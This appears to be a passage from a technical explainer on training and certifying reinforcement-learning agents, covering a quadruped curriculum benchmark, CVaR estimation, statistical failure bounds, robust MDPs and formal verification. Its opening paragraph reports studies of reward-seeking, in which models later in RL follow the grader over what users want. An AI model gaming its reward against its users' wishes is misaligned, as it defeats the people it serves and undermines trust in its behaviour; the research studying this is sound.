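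Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained versions of a model on synthetic documents stating that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users, or another authority, wanted a different one, then checked which the model followed. Versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the grader more often. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so it may depend on the model or its training.

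More varied training helped the agent in CoinRun, but it could make this problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that as training tasks become more diverse, reasoning about the reward becomes more likely to prevail because it helps in every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal way to measure such pressures and makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computation. Neither result is a reason to avoid varied levels, which can still separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, but they don't separate what the user wants from what the grader rewards.

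Even when the reward is accurate, regret does not distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. A regret of 0.4 could mean that a robot took a long detour, or that it reached its goal quickly and broke something on the way. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism of theoretical work that measures performance against the best possible outcome, and propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. In the cheese mazes that baseline is 0, and no policy can score lower, so a mouse with the wrong goal can waste time but cannot do harm. For a robot in a real building, a developer would need to estimate the baseline separately.

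## Testing the finished agent and what a certificate would require

A developer can test a finished policy without knowing which curriculum produced it. The easiest test is to measure average success on random levels, but testing on held-out levels, measuring success on the fraction of levels where the policy performs worst, and searching for failures can each reveal more. A claim about untested levels requires a statistical bound or a proof.

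### Fourteen curricula on five robots

A comparison of fourteen curricula by Gilewicz and colleagues in October 2026 shows how much the choice of test levels matters. They ran each curriculum on five simulated four-legged robots (W01-TEK, Go1, Go2, Barkour and Spot) with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 350 runs. All runs on a given robot used the same learning algorithm and number of training steps, except that PAIRED also had to simulate its second agent.

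Eight numbers and a random seed describe each level, setting the slope and roughness of the ground and the size of stairs, gaps and blocks. The policy cannot see the terrain ahead. It succeeds if the robot never falls and ends the episode at least a set distance from its starting point.

Ten of the curricula were versions of PLR, SFL, ACCEL and PAIRED. The other four were simpler:

- Plain randomisation drew levels from the full range of terrain.
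- An easy control shrank every random level to a tenth of its difficulty.
- A mixed control shrank each level by a random amount.
- The terrain curriculum common in robotics made a patch of ground harder when at least half the robots on it succeeded, and easier when they covered less than half the distance they should have.

The two controls ignore the student's progress, so they show how much of a curriculum's advantage comes simply from easier terrain.

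The main test used 2,048 random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, because most of the robots could rarely cross the hardest ones. The held-out test used seven kinds of regular terrain, such as stairs, trenches and waves, that appeared in no curriculum. In the table, the first percentage is the success rate on random levels and the second is the rate on held-out terrain.

| Robot | Best on random levels | Best on held-out terrain | Plain randomisation |
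|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL with growing obstacles: 91.2, 59.0 | The same | 84.5, 52.5 |
| Go1 | ACCEL with learning progress: 64.0, 40.4 | Terrain curriculum: 62.3, 45.8 | 34.9, 30.2 |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum: 34.1, 27.7 | ACCEL: 27.8, 33.4 | 20.0, 20.4 |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum: 60.1, 42.8 | SFL: 31.1, 45.2 | 20.9, 22.3 |
| Spot | PAIRED with two-way copying: 17.9, 23.2 | The same | 14.9, 9.9 |

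The best method changed between the two tests for three robots, and the reversal was sharpest for Barkour. On that robot, SFL did best on held-out terrain but solved only about half as many random levels as the terrain curriculum.

Much of the gain on random levels came without a teacher. On Barkour, plain randomisation solved 20.9% of these levels, the easy control 59.5% and the best method 60.1%. On held-out terrain, the easy control reached only 28.3%, about a quarter of the way from plain randomisation to the best method. The random levels also favoured the easy control because they were close in difficulty to its training terrain. At half of full difficulty, the easy control solved 20.9% of Barkour's levels and the terrain curriculum solved 29.2%.

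No method was best for every robot and set of levels. Gilewicz and colleagues tested each robot on four sets of levels, and for each pairing they listed the best method and any that were not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum appeared on 13 of the 20 lists, ACCEL on 11, ordinary PAIRED on one, and plain randomisation and PLR on none. PAIRED with two-way copying performed best on Spot but succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes on Go2.

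A method can also make a list because of noise. On W01-TEK, PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70.3% on the random levels and made the list because its runs varied too much for a statistical test to show it was worse. The easy control averaged 90.2% with very consistent runs and did not make the list. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons, and success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped. The rankings are therefore a guide to which methods to try first.

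Each of these figures is an average over five policies, but a builder deploys only one. On Go2, ACCEL with learning progress had a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points between runs, so the deployed policy needs its own test. If the builder chose it for its held-out score, that score will tend to be too high, and an unbiased estimate requires testing the policy on new levels.

### The worst quarter of levels

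CVaR is meant to expose failures that an average hides, but a common way of calculating it gives badly wrong answers.

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every one of 2,000 levels, and a tester runs four episodes on each. By chance, about 125 levels will show no successes and 500 will show one. The worst quarter will then consist of the 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one, so its average success rate will be

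(375 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.19.

The true figure is 0.5, because all the levels are equally hard. Gilewicz and colleagues found the same 0.19 in a simulation. To correct the error, they run every level in two separate batches of four episodes, pick the worst levels using one batch, and score them on the other. They then swap the batches and average the two results, which gave 0.49 in the simulation.

The two-batch method errs in the opposite direction, overestimating CVaR, when some levels really are harder. Suppose the policy succeeds 40% of the time on a quarter of the levels and 60% of the time on the rest, so the true CVaR over the worst quarter is 0.40. Four episodes per level are too few to separate the two groups reliably, and slightly more than half of the levels picked as the worst would come from the easier group. The two-batch method would give about 0.51, and the naive method about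 0.20. More episodes per level would bring both closer to 0.40.

This makes some of the robot results hard to interpret. On W01-TEK, ACCEL with growing obstacles averaged 91.2% on random levels, and its CVaR over the worst quarter was also 91.2%. Its failures may have had little to do with the terrain. Each episode also includes random commands to walk and turn, and on Go1 even a robot that followed them perfectly would cover the required distance on only about 70% of levels. Four episodes may also have been too few to identify the hardest levels.

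Terrain clearly mattered more on Barkour, where the terrain curriculum had an average of 60.1% but a CVaR of 51.9%, and SFL had an average of 31.1% but a CVaR of 19.4%. Gilewicz and colleagues conclude that, except on Spot, the methods with the best averages did not achieve them by giving up the hardest levels. The evidence supports this for large groups of levels, but a policy that always failed on 1% of levels would lose at most 4 percentage points of CVaR over the worst quarter, which could easily go unnoticed.

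Monette and colleagues tested policies from ten seeds per method on various fractions of the worst solvable levels. In ordinary mazes, NCC had a large lead on CVaR even though the methods' learning curves largely overlapped. They suggest that regret may ultimately produce more robust policies, even if learnability is better for learning. In XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, where they had no exact regret, the CVaR results roughly matched the averages. CVaR is worth reporting because it changed the conclusion in one of the three environments.

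These tests leave out unsolvable levels, on which every policy scores zero. A route search can identify unsolvable mazes, but nobody has an equivalent for rough ground. When Gilewicz and colleagues restrict a test to solvable terrain, they count a level as solvable if any run of any method on that robot succeeded there at least once. Adding a better method to the comparison could therefore lower the scores of all the others.

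### Searching for failures

If a policy fails on one level in 100,000, a random sample of 2,000 levels has a 98% chance of containing no failures. A search looks for failures deliberately, and searches produced both the attackers that beat KataGo and the terrains evolved to trip the robot Cassie.

A simple search raises one source of difficulty at a time. Gilewicz and colleagues did this with seven terrain features to find where a robot's success rate dropped to 50%. The W01-TEK robot could climb 4 cm stairs after training with plain randomisation, and 5 cm stairs, the highest tested, after training with several of the other curricula. No policy for Go2 or Spot could cross even the narrowest gaps. These results help a builder decide what to fix next, but this kind of search would not detect that a policy which handles stairs and slopes separately falls when they occur together.

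As with the Go attacks, a search may find no failure because it was a poor search. But a search that is certain to find the worst case, if there is one, amounts to a proof, and the mathematics of robust decision-making shows when such a search is practical.

### What a test without failures proves

A random test can support a claim about untested levels if the tester draws the levels independently from a stated distribution. Suppose a policy completes 1,000 episodes, each on a freshly drawn level, without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

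q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%. A formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 extends this to tests with failures. One failure in 1,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.47%, and ten raise it to about 1.7%. The formula suits pass/fail results better than the more general bound for average scores described at the start, which would give a limit of 3.9% for 1,000 episodes without failures.

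The limit applies to a single episode, so a robot that fails 0.3% of the time and runs 1,000 episodes a day will fail about three times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a failure.

The episodes also have to be independent. Suppose the tester draws 100 levels and runs ten episodes on each. If the policy always fails on 3% of levels and always succeeds on the rest, there is a 5% chance that the 100 include no bad levels. The 1,000 successes therefore give a limit of 3%, ten times weaker than before.

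Choosing between policies also weakens the result. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing the 1,000-episode test. If a builder tests 20 such policies from different seeds or stages of training, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To correct for this, the builder can retest the chosen policy on new levels, or divide the 5% error allowance equally among the 20 policies, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

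The most serious restriction is that the limit on the failure rate applies only to the test distribution. If the policy fails only at narrow gaps, and these make up 0.2% of the test levels, it could pass the test and then fail half the time on a site where half the ground has such gaps. If no kind of level is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. The test gives no limit for levels it could never have produced.

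### Robust Markov decision processes

A different approach is to calculate the worst case over a stated range of conditions. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, its actions, its rewards and the probability of each next state. In a robust version, these probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set 𝒫. The worst case for a policy π is

min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

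where R is the expected discounted return. For a maze agent, 𝒫 might allow any chance of slipping between 0 and 5% on each tile.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that even this calculation can be NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known. The proof uses an environment with one rewarding state, where an adversary tries to delay the agent's return as long as possible. The longest guaranteed delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be hard, and any algorithm that could always find the worst case would also solve that problem.

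The calculation becomes practical if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently, a condition called rectangularity. The worst-case value v(s) of each state then satisfies

v(s) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

The computer starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds cut it to a hundredth of its original size. This kind of search can prove that a weakness is absent because it in effect tries every adversary.

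Independence can make the certified success rate too low. Suppose a drone flies through two passages in a steady wind from the left or the right. A left wind causes a crash 20% of the time in the first passage and never in the second, and a right wind does the reverse. The drone succeeds 80% of the time in either wind. A rectangular set includes the case where the wind changes direction between the passages, so the certified success rate is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

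Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, build the uncertainty set from data. They count how often each action led to each outcome and use Clopper and Pearson's formula to put an interval around each probability. They then compute a policy and its worst-case value. The policy does at least that well in the true environment with a chosen confidence, which was 99.99% in their learning experiments.

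Their largest example was a drone model with 262,144 states and about 21.7 million transitions, where each probability could be off by up to 0.025. Calculating the exact worst-case value took about 35 minutes. An approximation that can only err on the safe side gave the same value to two decimal places in just over three minutes.

The method assumes a known, finite list of states and an environment whose probabilities stay the same. It also requires knowing which parts of the state affect which others, but this knowledge greatly reduces the data needed. In an aircraft-avoidance task, 60,000 simulated flights were enough for a guarantee that took a million flights without that knowledge.

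A single 16 × 16 maze has at most 1,024 combinations of position and direction, few enough to check them all. If the policy has no memory, a builder could query the network in every state and compute its worst case over all allowed slip rates. Many maze agents have memory, which multiplies the number of states. Covering every wall layout as well would mean repeating the calculation for up to 2²⁵⁶ mazes.

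### Bounds for new environments

When there are too many environments to list, a certificate can cover a random draw from them. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, consider a drone that meets new weather each day. The tester does not know how likely each kind of weather is, and can learn what a particular day's weather does only by flying in it. The method has four steps:

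1. Collect sample environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set by any method.
3. In each verification environment, record trajectories and calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance.
4. Take the lowest of these bounds as the guarantee, and compute the largest plausible risk that a new environment will fall below it.

With 300 verification environments and up to a million trajectories in each, the drone's guaranteed probability of completing its task was 0.7100. Its true probability in the worst of those environments was 0.7110, so the guarantee was very tight. With 99% confidence, the chance that the drone's probability of success in a new environment would be below the guarantee was at most 2.7%. If the tester could measure performance in each environment exactly, this limit would be about 1.5%.

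The test models had between 7 and 80,980 states. The version used in the experiments assumes that the tester knows which transitions are possible, but the theorem also holds with other ways of bounding performance in each environment, including some that treat the environment as a black box. In every case, the verification environments and the new one must be drawn independently from the same distribution. Sampling environments this way could be slow for a real drone, since collecting 300 of them would take most of a year if each day provided one kind of weather.

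PAC-Bayes bounds take another route, by using one set of data both to choose a policy and to certify it. They apply to a distribution ρ over network weights, from which the agent draws its policy at random. Before seeing the data, the builder fixes a reference distribution μ. A typical bound is

average true loss ≤ average measured loss + [KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/κ.

KL measures how far ρ has moved from μ, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, Ψ accounts for randomness in the data, and κ is a constant chosen in advance. The bound holds for every ρ at once, so trying many candidates does not invalidate it, but it gets looser as ρ moves farther from μ.

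Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive such a bound for reinforcement learning, where each step depends on the one before. Earlier bounds were often too loose to rule anything out, but this one gave informative values on several simulated control tasks with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used neural-network algorithm. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the starting state stops mattering after a finite number of steps. The certificate covers the expected return over further episodes in the same environment, so it would not apply if someone moved a wall.

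Other researchers have used PAC-Bayes bounds to certify robot policies for unseen environments. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses that these guarantees depend on how the data were generated. In an automatic curriculum, the teacher picks levels in response to the student's earlier results, so the student's success rate on those levels is not a fair estimate of its success rate elsewhere. A builder who wants a certificate should set aside a random sample of levels that the teacher never uses. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) similarly computes PAC-Bayes bounds from validation data, with a reference distribution that does not depend on that data.

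### Formal verification of neural controllers

Formal verification tries to prove that a controller is safe from every starting point in a continuous region. One common technique, reachability analysis, begins with a set of possible starting states, such as every position within 10 cm of a given point. It bounds what the controller could output anywhere in that set, then bounds where the robot could be one step later, including the effect of any allowed disturbance. It repeats this for each step of the episode. If the bounds never touch an obstacle, no starting point in the set can lead to a collision.

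The bounds have to err on the large side, and the excess builds up. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. A program that treats the two occurrences of x in x − x as unrelated will conclude that the result lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. A network contains many such dependencies. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), these methods work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and direct verification of planners with millions is intractable. In the paper's solution, the large network generates a path and a small, verified controller follows it, which certifies the combined system over a continuous range of starting states.

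The quadruped policies in the benchmark have 896 hidden units, near the top of that range. But verification also needs a mathematical model of the robot, the ground and every allowed disturbance. A walking robot is a hard case because the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot touches down.

Other methods train the controller and its proof together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) pairs the controller with a measure of distance under which any two trajectories move closer together. If this holds throughout a region, the controller can recover from small disturbances there. To keep the bounds tight, the method accounts for dependencies between repeated uses of a variable, as in x − x.

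*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a second network as evidence that a controlled system subject to continuous random noise will reach its target and avoid unsafe states. This evidence is a proof only if the second network satisfies certain inequalities everywhere in the region. The method divides the region into cells, bounds the violation in each cell, and trains until the bounds add up to zero.

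Dividing a region into cells takes a lot of computation when the region has many dimensions. W01-TEK has 12 motorised joints, so its joint angles and velocities alone make 24 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten slices would give 10²⁴ cells.

### What a curriculum can contribute

These certificates, like the simpler bounds described at the start, do not require the policy to come from a curriculum. Further training changes a certified policy's weights, so the old certificate no longer applies.

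A curriculum can still make a certificate much easier to obtain. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 independent episodes without a failure. If better training lowers the failure rate to 0.01%, the chance rises to 90%. The teacher's stored levels are also a ready-made collection of hard cases for a failure search, but they cannot serve as the random sample for a statistical bound.

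The minimax-regret theorem covers every level, but it can't replace testing the finished agent, because checking that a finished run meets the theorem's conditions would require the same bound on regret that the theorem is meant to provide.

Methods that train a controller and its proof together are a better objection, because their training does end with a certificate. That certificate is valid because a calculation covers the whole stated region for the final weights. If *Training with Hard Constraints* stops with a loss slightly above zero, it has proved nothing, however well the controller performs. A teacher that samples levels could help such a method find good weights sooner, but the method would still have to do the calculation over the region.

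Repeated training runs can also support a statistical claim about the training procedure. If 59 independent runs all produce policies that pass a fixed test, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will pass it too. The quadruped benchmark used five seeds, and if all five passed, the figure would be only 55%. A builder who needs one good robot controller would do better to spend that effort testing the controller itself.

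The hardest part of certifying an agent may be stating the set of situations the certificate should cover. Checking a proof or a statistical sample does not establish whether the simulated terrain includes everything a robot will walk on.
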